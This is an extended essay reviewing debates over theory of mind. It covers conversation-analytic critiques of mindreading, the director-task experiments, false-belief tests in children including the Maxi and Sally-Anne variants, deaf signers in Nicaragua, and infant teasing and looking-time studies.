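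People can expose misunderstandings in conversation, but they do not always do so. In the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, a caller to an American radio show told the host that the United States was "there" under the United Nations. The caller meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam, which they had also been discussing, and asked where he had got that "cockeyed idea". Each decided that the other was ill-informed or ill-tempered, and by the end they were almost shouting. The host realised what had happened only when the caller rang back later in the programme with a page reference from the *World Almanac*. Every turn had made enough sense as a reply to the one before it, so neither man had noticed that they were talking about different countries. Schegloff also allows that people may have hidden agendas that never surface in any particular turn, and that a speaker who notices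 a misunderstanding may let it pass.

### "I think", "I know", "she believes"

Antaki (2004), in *Reading minds or dealing with interactional implications?*, draws a more radical conclusion from this view of talk. Theory of mind, he says, holds that people get along by reading each other's minds, and that a psychologist can test how good they are at it by asking what they and others believe or think. In his view this sets an "impossibly high" standard for ordinary competence. It assumes that a statement about someone's beliefs could in principle be checked against a known object, like a statement about the contents of a cupboard. He denies that mental words work like that. He thinks people get along by judging what the other person is visibly doing. Zebrach's pointing implies that he is answering a question about shelters, and Annie has to deal with that implication if she wants her list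 of roads. When people do use words like "believe" and "think", Antaki says, we should see them as performing an action rather than reporting a mental state.

A radio caller, told that the United Nations had nothing to do with it, answered "I think you're wrong." He was disagreeing, and "I think" made the disagreement a little more polite. The philosopher J. O. Urmson pointed out in 1952 that such phrases often work like a remark in brackets. Someone who says "The meeting is at three, I think" is talking about the meeting, and adds "I think" to show the listener how far to rely on the statement.

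"I know" usually has the opposite effect. J. L. Austin compared it in 1946 to "I promise", because someone who says it gives others his word and can expect blame if he turns out to be wrong. A speaker can also use it to claim that he understood all along. In another of Schegloff's recordings, Vic asks James, a fellow janitor, whether he has got his "thing" today, meaning a tax refund. James says that he keeps his thing with him all the time. A bystander explains that Vic means the other thing, and James replies that he knows what Vic means and is just kidding.

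Coulter observes that "It slipped my mind" means, among other things, "I forgot it". People commonly say it to excuse themselves. *From reading minds to social interaction* (2013) examines children's "I want" and concludes that theory of mind and its favoured methods obscure the social nature of taking part in interaction. A child at the table who says "I want more peas" is asking for peas, not informing her parent of a desire.

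In the third person, verbs like "believe" and "think" often show that the speaker is not endorsing a claim. An estate agent who says of the seller, "She believes the roof was replaced last year," passes the claim on without vouching for it. Saying "She thought it was Thursday" can excuse a friend who missed a dinner by explaining what looked like rudeness as a mistake.

But the excuse works only if she did think it was Thursday. When the radio host understood his mistake, he said "I thought you were talking about Vietnam" to explain why he had argued. He excused himself by reporting a false belief. If he had known all along that the caller meant Korea, the excuse would have been a lie. So Antaki is wrong to treat doing something and reporting something as alternatives. John Searle raised a related objection to views like Austin's, that words keep their meaning even when the speaker isn't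 performing the act they supposedly perform. "If she thinks it's on Thursday, she'll miss it" neither hedges nor excuses anyone, yet "thinks" means the same as it does in "She thinks it's on Thursday."

Antaki's better point is that people can check such reports against the conversation itself. The caller could test the host's excuse against the quarrel they had just had, since everything the host had said was consistent with his thinking the subject was Vietnam. This evidence was public, like the criteria Wittgenstein described. A theory-theorist can agree, and add that the host's belief also produced the remarks.

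James's joke is more awkward for the critics. His answer displayed a misunderstanding that he didn't have, so what a turn displays can differ from what the speaker understands. The critics can fairly reply that he cleared it up himself within seconds, and that nobody would have laughed if answers did not normally show how people had understood the question.

### A quarrel among the critics

The critics agree that mental words are not labels for private events, but they have argued about what follows. In a footnote to their 2004 paper, Sharrock and Coulter wrote that McHoul and Rapley showed only "the narrowest of grasps" of what Wittgenstein said about mental words, and complained that the pair had attacked a doctrine they called "Coulterism". McHoul and Rapley replied that they meant the label kindly and, apart from their worry about correcting ordinary speakers, were very sympathetic to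 the position. Their main target had been "folk cognitivism", a view they took from Jack Bilmes, who had argued against Coulter about whether people refer to internal occurrences. They also apologised for forgetting that Coulter had analysed their chief example, "I just had a thought", more than twenty years earlier.

Jonathan Potter and Derek Edwards, at Loughborough University, are leading figures in discursive psychology, which studies how people describe and invoke mental matters in everyday talk and has much in common with Antaki's approach. Coulter (1999), in *Discourse and mind*, complained that discursive psychology still contained "Cartesian residua" and confused the analysis of concepts with the empirical study of speech. Potter and Edwards answered him in *Rethinking Cognition*. Sharrock renewed the charge in his chapter *Closet cartesianism in discursive psychology*, written for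 the 2009 book.

The accusation is strange, since discursive psychologists set out to rid psychology of Descartes, but the radio host's remark helps explain it. A discursive psychologist would ask what he achieved by saying "I thought you were talking about Vietnam", and would normally leave open whether he really had thought so. To a follower of Wittgenstein, leaving it open seems to concede that the real answer lies in something private that recordings can't capture. On this view, the psychologist still accepts Descartes's private realm and merely declines to discuss it.

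Sharrock's objections go beyond this school. In *Whose tent are we in?*, Lynch describes him as a critic of all attempts to turn everyday expressions into stable scientific concepts, including those of close colleagues. Lynch traces this criticism to the philosopher Peter Winch's doubts about the idea of a social science.

Discursive psychologists can say they are simply being modest when they leave open what people think. A historian can study how people used oaths in court without deciding whether God was listening. But findings from this approach cannot show that people do without mindreading. A transcript can show that "I think" softens a disagreement, but not how the speaker judged that this listener needed it softened.

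Coulter has a point that transcripts can't teach us what "know" means, since we have to understand the word before we can sort the examples. But it is hard to imagine anyone discovering by reflection alone that people interrupt their own repairs to put the parts in order.

### Fitting words to a listener

Speakers choose their words for the person they are talking to. Conversation analysts call this recipient design, and both sides of the debate accept that it happens. A woman might say "Charlie" to a friend who knows her son-in-law and "my son-in-law, Charlie" to one who doesn't. This example comes from *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension*, which treats keeping track of differences in knowledge as a requirement of conversation. According to this argument, she needs some record of what each friend knows to choose between the two phrases, and such a record is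 already a simple model of a mind.

The critics could say that she only has to remember who was at the wedding. But she uses that memory to work out what the friend will understand, which is hard to distinguish from keeping track of what the friend knows.

Speed is a further worry, because talk is fast and a large body of evidence suggests that attributing beliefs is slow and taxing. According to *Mindreading in Conversation*, the difficulty lies in keeping someone else's belief separate from one's own picture of reality, which cooperative talk does not necessarily require. The friend who knows Charlie, for instance, knows something that the speaker also takes to be true.

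Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, tested whether adults take account of what a partner knows when they have to. A "director", who was working for the experimenters, told the participant which everyday objects to move in a four-by-four grid between them. The director couldn't see some of the objects. In one case both could see a cassette tape, but only the participant knew about a roll of sticky tape, so when the director asked for "the tape", she had to mean the cassette.

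The participants tried to move the hidden object in 30% of such cases. Of all participants, 71% did so at least once in four opportunities and 46% at least twice. Nobody did so when the instruction didn't fit the hidden object, for example when it was a battery. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* recounts how the experimenters had tried hard to make the director's ignorance obvious by having participants put the object into an opaque bag themselves and swap roles with the director during practice. These steps made no difference, and neither did giving the director a false belief about what was in the bag. Keysar and his colleagues concluded that adults have a sophisticated theory of mind but do not reliably use it to interpret what others do.

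The critics can take this as evidence that everyday understanding doesn't depend on mentalising. But in the other 70% of cases the participants did leave the hidden object alone, which needs explaining. *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* reviews research finding that speakers under time pressure fall back on their own point of view, so taking the other person's seems to require effort.

Daphna Heller and colleagues challenged the experiment in 2008, pointing out that the hidden object was often the better match for the words, since "the tape" suits a roll of sticky tape better than a cassette. Others attributed the errors to the task's heavy demands on selective attention. But *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* reports that adults made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule, so attention alone probably can't account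 for the errors.

Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, suspected that the script was causing listeners' errors. They repeated the experiment online with typed messages. When directors had to send the original wording, participants went for the hidden object in 43% of cases, and all but one of 14 did so at least once. When another 28 directors could write what they liked, the figure fell to 24%. People who choose their own words add detail when they know that some objects are out of their sight, and write "the red airplane" even if they can see only one airplane. Hawkins and Goodman argue that listeners expect this care, so when they hear a bare "the tape", they reasonably pick the object it fits best and are misled if the director is reading from a script.

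These samples were small, but Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, found a larger difference with 116 pairs. The error rate was 51% with the scripted wording and 20% without it. Three of the eight sets of objects accounted for most of the remaining errors. The worst was a round hairbrush with a flat one hidden nearby, where hardly any extra detail would have helped. Keysar's figures are therefore better evidence of how adults respond to unusually unhelpful instructions than of how often they ignore a partner's point of view in ordinary talk.

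Hawkins and Goodman see the result as a success for theory of mind, because the listeners were relying on expectations about what a speaker in the director's position would say. The critics needn't accept this. The 2018 paper leaves open how speakers come to give more information when some objects are hidden from them. It mentions that they may treat the covered cells as a general cue to say more, without considering any particular hidden object. Listeners might likewise just be used to people saying enough. The error rates don't show whether listeners are relying on this habit or on a model of the speaker's mind. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill say in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (2026) that psychologists have paid little attention to such questions because they have mostly asked whether people have the concepts for mindreading and have designed tests to show the ability at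 its best.

The experimenters counted a reach for the wrong object as a failure, but in a conversation it would be equivalent to Zebrach's pointing. The director would see a hand moving towards a covered cell and say "No, I mean the cassette." The online game provided a crude form of this correction. It put a wrongly moved object back, notified both players of the error and prompted them to try again. The error rate fell from 43% to 30% over the four critical instructions in the 2018 experiment.

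## The false-belief test: what a child is asked to do

A child who takes the false-belief test usually gets no second chance, unlike a listener who moved the wrong object in the online grid game. The experimenter notes whether the child's answer was right.

### Maxi and the chocolate

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, acted out their stories with dolls and matchboxes. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother uses some of it for a cake and puts the rest in a different cupboard. Maxi comes back hungry. The experimenter asks the child to point to where Maxi will look for the chocolate.

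The children were between three and nine, and each saw two stories of this kind. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains few of the mistakes, because the four- to six-year-olds who pointed to the wrong place could usually still say where the chocolate had been at first.

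In the next part of the story, Maxi wanted either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to tell a friend the truth. In 85% of cases, children who had said that he would look in the old cupboard also correctly said that he would send the friend there and the rival to the new cupboard, where the chocolate really was.

The test works only if Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is. Daniel Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff's paper had pointed out that we can often predict what people will do without considering their beliefs. If the chocolate had stayed put, a child could predict where Maxi would look just by knowing where it was. She needs to consider his belief only when it differs from the facts. In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the story into what is now the standard version, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box.

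By the late 1990s researchers had varied the test in so many ways that they disagreed about the basic result. Some reported three-year-olds who passed, and others five-year-olds who failed. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled the results. In the 362 best-controlled conditions in which children judged someone else's belief, the proportion of correct answers, *p*, followed a simple equation:

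ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, about four in five answers to the false-belief test were wrong. At 44 months half were correct, and a year later about three quarters were.

That last figure matters because nearly all the tests offered two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of 41 months or younger did reliably worse than guessing, and children of 48 months or older did reliably better. The younger children consistently expected Maxi to look where the chocolate actually was.

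Children's scores did not depend on whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a real person, or on whether the experimenter asked where he would look, what he would think or what he would say. They did just as badly when asked about their own past mistakes. A three-year-old who expects crayons in a crayon box and finds sweets will often say she thought all along that it held sweets. At 44 months, American children were right half the time, Australian children 69% of the time and Japanese children 40%. But scores rose with age in much the same way everywhere, including among Baka hunter-gatherers in Africa and Quechua speakers in Peru.

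Scores at 44 months did rise from 50% to about two thirds if the experimenter presented the move as a trick on Maxi, the child moved the chocolate herself, or the chocolate was gone by the time of the question. However, these changes helped older children as much as younger ones, and even the best combination did not bring children under 40 months reliably above chance.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief changes between about two and a half and five. Their evidence is that younger children make a systematic mistake, as if applying a wrong principle, and then stop making it across many superficially different tasks. Children also misjudge their own past beliefs as badly as other people's, so they do not seem to learn what belief is by introspection, which is a problem for simulation theory. The improvement across tasks also seems to meet Gareth Evans's requirement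 that abilities which depend on the same tacit knowledge should appear together.

Carpendale and Lewis (2004), in *Constructing an understanding of mind*, object that consistent results on one procedure are little evidence of what kind of change produced them. They cite Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie's remark that children improve with age on most tasks. The pooled studies also left out tests of deceptive behaviour, of children's explanations of mistakes and of their eye movements. If Evans's requirement is to mean anything, it has to cover what children do with other people's mistakes outside the test, where the abilities appear at different times. In one diary study, parents described many deceptions by young children who were known to fail false-belief tests. Children between three and four also say things like "I thought this was a crocodile, but it's an alligator."

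### A question from someone who knows the answer

Suppose Ella, who is three, takes the test at her nursery. An adult she has just met tells her a story about a doll called Maxi, then asks her a question the adult obviously knows the answer to. At home, if her brother were going to the wrong cupboard for some chocolate, Ella could shout that it had been moved, or keep quiet and eat it herself. Here she can't tell Maxi anything, and he can't answer.

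This is why Costall and Leudar object to the design of the experiments. The experimenters remove everything people ordinarily use to understand each other, until the only way to get the right answer is supposedly to work out an absent person's belief. They then take success as evidence that children understand people by working out their beliefs. Ella may fail, but she has understood that the adult was inviting her to do something, followed a story, waited for her turn and recognised a question. An explanation of how she understands people should cover these abilities too.

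Bloom and German (2000), who do not oppose theory of mind, make a similar complaint in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. They describe an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf. When the children later asked a parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards the shelf if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German suggest that psychologists may be obsessed with the false-belief test because it is the one measure of theory of mind that young children are bad at.

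Critics of the false-belief test doubt that failing it has much to do with understanding belief. If an experimenter photographs a scene and then changes the scene, three-year-olds are bad at saying what the photograph shows, although this task doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. They also struggle to say where an object would have been if something had not happened. So a child who knows that beliefs can be false may still fail the test because she finds it hard to set aside what she knows.

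Children may also misunderstand the question. A child may take "Where will Sally look for her marble?" to mean "Where will Sally have to look to find it?" Westra's *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (2016) reviews several attempts to test this. When Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie asked three-year-olds where Sally would look *first*, the children tended to pass. Hansen got much better answers by first telling children that he and they both knew where the marble was, then asking where Sally thought it was.

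In *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (2020), the experimenters kept Maxi's story but changed who asked the question. For some of the 62 three-year-olds, the questioner was a small humanoid robot, introduced as ignorant and slow but keen to learn, and the child's job was to teach it. Significantly more children passed with the robot than with a human adult. A child has good reason to suspect that an adult who asks where the chocolate is wants to check whether she knows, whereas the robot might need to be told.

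Wellman and colleagues had an answer to some of these objections. Adding words like "first" did improve scores in their pooled data, but only for the older children. They also found little sign that children change a correct answer because an adult keeps asking, since children gave the same answer to two similar false-belief questions 84% of the time. These findings don't address the robot experiment, which changed what the child thought the conversation was for.

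### Where the puppet will go and where she should go

Ben-Yami, Ben-Yami and Ben-Yami (2019), in *What does the so-called False Belief Task actually check?*, suggest a more specific misunderstanding. Adults often ask small children "Where will Jack put the ball?" when they mean "Where should you put it, Jack?" A child who has learned the word "will" in such exchanges may think that the experimenter wants to know where Maxi *should* look, and the new cupboard is the right answer to that question.

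In one test, children in Hungarian kindergartens watched a video in which a large bear, who boasts of beating up cute little puppets, hides in front of a red screen. A cute little puppet comes out where she can't see him and announces that she is going to stand in front of the red screen. The child has to say whether she will go to the red screen or the green one. Nobody has said anything false, and the child need only repeat what the puppet said. But a child who thinks the question is about where the puppet should go will choose green.

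Of the 20 children who failed a false-belief test with the same screens, 14 also failed the bear test, compared with 5 of the 23 who passed the false-belief test. Ten of the 17 youngest children failed both tests and seven of the eight oldest passed both, so some of the connection may be only because older children do better at most things.

*Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs* (Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer, 2022) describes the general form of a rival explanation. According to Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler, three-year-olds explain actions by facts that give people good reason to act, and do not yet see that people act on the facts as they take them to be. Such a child could understand "will" correctly. She would expect Maxi to go to the chocolate because he has good reason to go there, and she might expect the puppet to avoid the bear because it has good reason to do so. The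 bear test can't distinguish this child from one who has misheard "will" as "should".

Ben-Yami and colleagues therefore tried a question that is hard to misunderstand. In their video, a princess puts her sweets in one box, a king moves them to another, and she comes back for them. A curtain falls, the children hear a lid squeak, and the experimenter asks "Where is the princess?" Sixteen of 32 children aged two to three and a half pointed to the right box. Ben-Yami and colleagues call the result encouraging, since children of that age usually do much worse. But guessing would also produce about half, and the children under three did better than those who had just turned three, which suggests considerable noise. The researchers admit that the video was poor and the work unfinished.

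Three-year-olds' success in versions of the test meant to be easier for them has not always been replicated. Paula Rubio-Fernández and Bart Geurts found that many more of them passed when they could act out the ending with a toy figure, but *Reliability and generalizability of an acted-out false belief task in 3-year-olds* reports that children did no better this way than in the standard test.

Wording and setting clearly affect children's answers, but nobody has shown that they account for the whole change at four.

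### When Maxi is right

In the control version of the story, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to a new cupboard, so he knows where it is. Researchers long treated this version as a simple check that children were following the story. Three-year-olds generally answer correctly, but many four- and five-year-olds who pass the false-belief version wrongly say that Maxi will look in the old cupboard.

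William Fabricius, a psychologist at Arizona State University, thinks these children do not understand beliefs at all. According to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, he attributes their answers to "perceptual access reasoning". On this account, children have learned that people who can see something know about it and get things right, while people who can't see it don't know and get things wrong. When Maxi comes back and the cupboards are shut, he can't see the chocolate, so the child expects him to get it wrong. If there are only two cupboards, that means going to the empty one, which happens to be the correct answer in the false-belief version.

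A third cupboard separates the two explanations because it leaves two empty places where Maxi could look. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will choose the one where he left the chocolate. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that young children in Fabricius's experiments chose each empty place half the time. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that five- and six-year-olds did worse with four containers than children of that age usually do with two, though better than the 25% expected from guessing. For Fabricius's theory, the right comparison is a third, the score expected from children who are sure only that the character will go to one of the three empty containers.

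Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues at Göttingen think the children do understand beliefs but that the true-belief question puzzles them. People don't normally ask what someone thinks unless he might be mistaken. If Maxi has just watched his mother put the chocolate in the new cupboard, and an adult asks where he will look for it, a thoughtful child may suspect a trick. Three-year-olds avoid this problem because they just say where the chocolate is.

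*Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* (2022) tested this explanation with 88 German children aged three to six. The experimenters asked about Maxi and also about signs, which could be correct or out of date. The children did about equally well on false beliefs and misleading signs. They again had trouble with true beliefs, but not with correct signs, where the question does not hint that somebody may be mistaken. Three-year-olds also got nearly every true-belief question right in the acted-out version, where they play along with the character instead of being quizzed.

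The children's ages are another difficulty for Fabricius, who thinks children come to understand beliefs at six or seven. In *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems* (2022), children between six and seven and a half were right 95% of the time about false beliefs but only 57% of the time about true ones. Only the oldest group, aged nine and ten, did better than chance with true beliefs. Eight-year-olds seem more likely to be looking for the point of a silly question than to think people forget what they have just seen. But Rakoczy's explanation doesn't account for why young children divide their answers evenly between two empty boxes.

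Either explanation is a problem for anyone who treats a single score as a measure of theory of mind. If Fabricius is right, many children have passed without considering what Maxi believes. If Rakoczy is right, children's answers depend on why they think an adult is asking, which fits the critics' description of the experiment as a social encounter. Theory-theorists can also use Rakoczy's result. Peter Carruthers argues that a child in the false-belief test has to interpret the experimenter as well as Maxi, and then judge what her own answer will convey, so the test involves more mindreading than its designers intended. The critics would reply that knowing what a question is for is part of knowing how to talk.

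### Learning to talk about beliefs

If children don't build a theory, the critics need another explanation of how they come to say that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the cupboard. Carpendale and Lewis start from the psychologist Michael Chapman's triangle of a child, another person and something they are both dealing with. Babies begin to take part in such triangles towards the end of their first year, when they follow an adult's gaze or point things out. Words like "look" and "see" grow out of these activities, and children learn when to use them from what people visibly do, an idea Carpendale and Lewis take from Wittgenstein's account of criteria.

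Children learn the criteria a few at a time. A young child may say that someone is "pretending" because of how he is acting, without considering what he knows or intends. She finds out that her use is incomplete when she talks to people who disagree with her. Suppose Ella insists that the biscuits are in the tin and her father says that they aren't. She assumes that they both live in the same world, where the biscuits are either in the tin or not, so she has to learn how people come to hold different opinions, for example that he has looked in the tin since she did. On this account, children do better when they move the chocolate themselves because they can do things with others before they can work things out about a stranger in a story. They also keep learning long after four, since passing the false-belief test doesn't help them understand how two people with the same information can reasonably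 disagree.

Gopnik and Wellman could fairly ask how much of this they need to reject. A child who revises her expectations when people disagree with her sounds a lot like a child who revises a theory when its predictions fail. Carpendale and Lewis reply that her knowledge is at first practical and does not consist of laws, and that when she later reasons about Maxi she imagines and coordinates familiar activities. This difference is real but hard to test by counting right answers.

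Hutto's narrative practice hypothesis concerns a later achievement, explaining why someone acted as they did. A child may know that people want things and can be mistaken, and still be unable to give such an explanation, which usually requires fitting a belief and a desire together. Hutto proposes that children learn to do this from stories about people who act for reasons, which adults tell and discuss with them. Little Red Riding Hood takes food to her grandmother because she wants her to feel better, and walks up to the bed because she thinks the wolf is her grandmother. While reading, a parent may ask why the girl isn't frightened, and correct or fill out the answer. After many stories, the child knows what this kind of explanation looks like and when people expect one, without having inferred a set of laws from behaviour.

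One objection is that a child can't follow Red Riding Hood unless she already grasps that the girl is mistaken, so she can't learn from the story that people make mistakes. Hutto can accept this, because he thinks children pick up the separate notions of wanting and believing earlier, largely in conversation. But then the narrative practice hypothesis explains how children learn to give reasons and leaves much of the false-belief test unexplained. A theory-theorist may also suspect that a child who applies what she learned from the story to a quarrel at nursery has extracted a general principle after all.

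### Deaf children and late conversations

If children learn to pass the false-belief test through conversation, those who have little of it should pass late. Deaf children of deaf parents learn sign language from birth and pass at about the same age as hearing children. Deaf children whose hearing parents sign little or not at all often pass much later. Nothing in their brains explains the delay. Westra notes that these children go through the same steps in the same order as other children, and that they improve sooner if taught with pictures of thought bubbles.

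When a school for children with special needs expanded in Managua, Nicaragua, in 1977, deaf pupils who had known only the gestures used in their own homes met and began to create a sign language. The first generation's version had no words for mental states, and the next generation enriched it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas later gave adults from both groups a false-belief test without words. The first group systematically failed it, and the second generally passed. When the researchers returned a few years later, the first group had mixed more with the younger signers and improved significantly.

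The signers were adults, so immature self-control can't explain their failures, and the test was nonverbal, so a confusing question can't explain them either. They had also lived among others for years before they could pass, which is strong evidence for the critics' view that people can get along without the ability the test measures. But the signers' improvement shows that the test measures something real, which people acquire through conversation.

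Theorists disagree about what conversation contributes to a child's understanding of beliefs. Carpendale and Lewis think conversation helps to make up that understanding. Westra thinks the concept of belief is there in infancy, and that talking teaches people when beliefs are relevant to a conversation. Theory-theorists think conversation supplies evidence for the child's theory. Ilgaz and Allen (2020), in *(Co-)Constructing a theory of mind*, argue that most existing research can't distinguish theory-theory from accounts like Carpendale and Lewis's, because both predict that children who hear more talk about minds will do better. Researchers have usually counted the mental words a parent uses, especially about characters in a book. They have paid less attention to how the parent asks what the child herself thinks, though the two accounts should differ most in their predictions about this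 kind of talk.

### What a pass is worth

Defenders of the test can point out that the alternative explanations its critics favour account for little of the variation in scores. In the meta-analyses that Westra reports, self-control and related abilities accounted for about 8% of the variation and language for about 10%. In the best-controlled studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled, children answered 98% of the control questions correctly, so most of them remembered where the chocolate had been and knew where it was now.

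Children's scores are also related to their lives outside the laboratory. In 2015 Virginia Slaughter and colleagues pooled 20 studies of just over 2,000 children and found that those who did better on theory-of-mind tests, including the false-belief test, were somewhat more popular with other children, with a correlation of 0.19. A year later Kana Imuta and colleagues found the same correlation between scores and kind and helpful behaviour across 76 studies. Marcella Caputi and colleagues followed Italian children from five to seven and found that higher scores at five predicted more helpful behaviour at six, which in turn predicted how well classmates accepted them at seven.

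These connections are real but weak. With a correlation of 0.19, the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in popularity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory of mind is the foundation of social life. Popularity may also improve theory of mind, because a well-liked child has more conversations to learn from.

A better defence gives up the larger claim. Moll and colleagues distinguish practical from theoretical understanding of beliefs. Toddlers show practical understanding when they deal with a mistaken person. Children develop theoretical understanding at four or five, and it lets them compare an absent person's view with the facts. The standard test measures only theoretical understanding, and Moll and colleagues agree with Carpendale and Lewis that understanding other people begins in interaction. But theoretical understanding also has everyday uses. Once Ella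 has it, she can tell her mother that her brother hit her because he wrongly thought she had eaten his chocolate.

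## Babies who tease, and babies tested by where they look

Ella could probably tease her father long before she could say where Maxi would look for his chocolate. At nine months, say, she holds out a biscuit, pulls it back just as he reaches for it, and watches his face, smiling. He laughs, so she holds it out again.

Reddy and her colleagues collected episodes like this by watching babies and interviewing their parents. According to *Just kidding*, a review of the evolutionary roots of playful teasing, they found teasing in babies as young as eight months. Some babies offered an object, or themselves, and then withdrew the offer. Others tried to do something forbidden, refused to do what the family expected, or took things people were using. They usually did this several times, looking at the other person and smiling while they waited for a reaction, and rarely repeated an act that had upset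 someone. For *Infant clowns*, Reddy (2001) interviewed the parents of babies aged 7 to 11 months. According to the parents, most of the babies deliberately repeated things that had made people laugh.

Toddlers tease with more knowledge of their victims than babies do. In the 1980s the psychologist Judy Dunn and her colleagues recorded how second-born children in England behaved at home with their mothers and older siblings. During their second year, some children began to take away a sibling's comfort blanket in the middle of a quarrel, or to spoil something the sibling treasured. One two-year-old girl, whose older sister had several imaginary friends, taunted her sister by claiming to be one of them, Allelujah. The taunt would have meant nothing to any other child. At that age, the girl would almost certainly have failed the false-belief test by saying that Maxi would go straight to the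 chocolate.

### What a baby has learned when she teases

Parents are biased witnesses. A father who finds his daughter funny may remember her failure to let go of a biscuit as a joke. This bias is a bigger problem for Reddy's interviews than for Dunn's records, which observers made as things happened. But similar episodes turn up in many families, and anyone can see a baby hold something out and snatch it back, though it is harder to say what she understands when she does it.

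Colle, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Just teasing*, think that to tease someone you have to be aware of rules and routines that you both know and of what you expect from each other, and be able to play with those expectations. If so, Ella at nine months already understands much of what theory-theorists thought children took years to work out.

She may also just have learned a trick. Perhaps she changed her mind about the biscuit the first time, her father laughed, and she did it again because she liked the laugh. Reddy found that babies repeat what has made people laugh and drop what upsets people, as we would expect if this explanation were right. *Showing and giving* describes a boy of eight months who held up an object in front of his mother, smiling at her and rocking, without looking at the object. She asked excitedly what it was. He might have been showing it to her, or he might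 have learned that holding things up excites her.

Learning from laughter would explain why Ella keeps doing it, but not what she has learned. She may have learned that a certain movement produces a pleasant noise, or that her father finds it funny when he tries to take the biscuit and can't. If she has learned only about the movement, she should be as likely to do it when he is looking away or hasn't put out his hand, which an experiment could test. Babies pull back as the hand arrives, which is modest evidence that they are responding to what the other person is doing. The critics have no reason to reject the idea that babies learn to tease, since they think children learn to understand people by dealing with them.

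### Engagement and "precursors"

Reddy and Morris use such episodes against theory-theory's picture of the baby as an onlooker. Ella's father is reaching because she offered him something, and he is laughing at her joke. She knows what he is doing because she is involved in it. This is second-person engagement, understanding someone by interacting with them rather than watching them. Reddy and Morris think it is the basic way of knowing a person, and that what a child can say about a doll in a story comes later and depends on it.

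Theory-theorists acknowledge babies' social lives but tend to describe what babies do as a "precursor" to theory of mind. Reddy and Morris object that this label protects the theory from evidence. Whatever a one-year-old does, a psychologist can say it isn't yet real understanding because the child does not yet have a theory of mind. Nothing babies do at home could then count against the claim that understanding people requires one.

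That is a fair complaint if "precursor" just means whatever happens before a child passes the test, but some psychologists mean something more definite. *The Role of Second-Person Information in the Development of Social Understanding* treats babies' early dealings with people as an essential but incomplete foundation. Until about four months, babies find people especially appealing, partly because babies can't yet see well or move much and people come to them. Once they can hold up their heads and reach for what they see, they become interested in things. On this account, they need this interest before they can understand that people's actions and attitudes are directed at things.

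In 1991 Dunn and her colleagues reported on 50 children whose families they had recorded when the children were 33 months old. Children whose families talked more about feelings, and about why people did things, were better at explaining mistaken beliefs at 40 months. One would expect this link if everyday engagement prepares children for false-belief tests, though Reddy and Morris would add that engagement is also worth understanding for its own sake.

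The critics have a stronger case when they complain about which babies psychologists study. Michael Tomasello proposed that a "revolution" at about nine months first allows babies to share interest in an object with someone else. *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* quotes the complaint that researchers who hold this view seldom study younger babies. It then describes a study that followed mothers and babies from four months, when the babies attended to one toy at a time and their mothers moved the toys nearer or further away.

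### A mother on a screen

If engagement matters to babies, they should notice when someone stops responding to them. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen tested this in 1985 with babies about two months old. Mother and baby sat apart and saw each other live on television screens. Later the experimenters played the baby a recording of her mother from a few minutes before. The face and the affectionate talk were the same, but her mother was no longer responding to her. The babies looked away more, smiled less and became unhappy.

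The experiment tested only a few babies, and they might have grown tired by the time the recording was played. In 1998 Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian failed to find the effect. Jacqueline Nadel and her colleagues then switched babies from the live picture to the recording and back again without a break. The babies looked at their mothers less during the recording and more when the live picture returned, so tiredness can't explain the difference. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests.

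In 2007 the philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a general account of why taking part should matter, called participatory sense-making. Psychologists usually ask how one person makes sense of another. De Jaegher and Di Paolo think that people also make sense of things together, and that an interaction can gain a momentum that neither person intends. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they may keep stepping to the same side and blocking each other, although each only wants to get past. Similarly, Ella's pulling back the biscuit becomes a joke partly because her father laughs and holds out his hand again. If he had sighed and turned away, it might have been a refusal.

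A theory-theorist can accept all this and still ask how Ella recognises a laugh as encouragement. The experiments with recordings do not answer this, because babies enjoy responsive things as well as responsive people. In 1972 John Watson reported that two-month-olds who could make a mobile turn by moving their heads soon began to smile and coo at it. But the recordings show that a baby may react quite differently to the same face depending on whether she is taking part or watching, which should make us cautious about experiments in which babies can only watch.

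### Looking longer and looking ahead

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old babies expected people to act on false beliefs. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so the experimenters measured looking time instead of asking questions. In one condition, a woman put a toy watermelon in one of two boxes. While she was behind closed doors, the toy moved to the other box. When she returned, some babies saw her reach into the box where she had left it, and others saw her reach into the box where it now was. The second group looked longer, as if they had expected her to reach into the wrong box.

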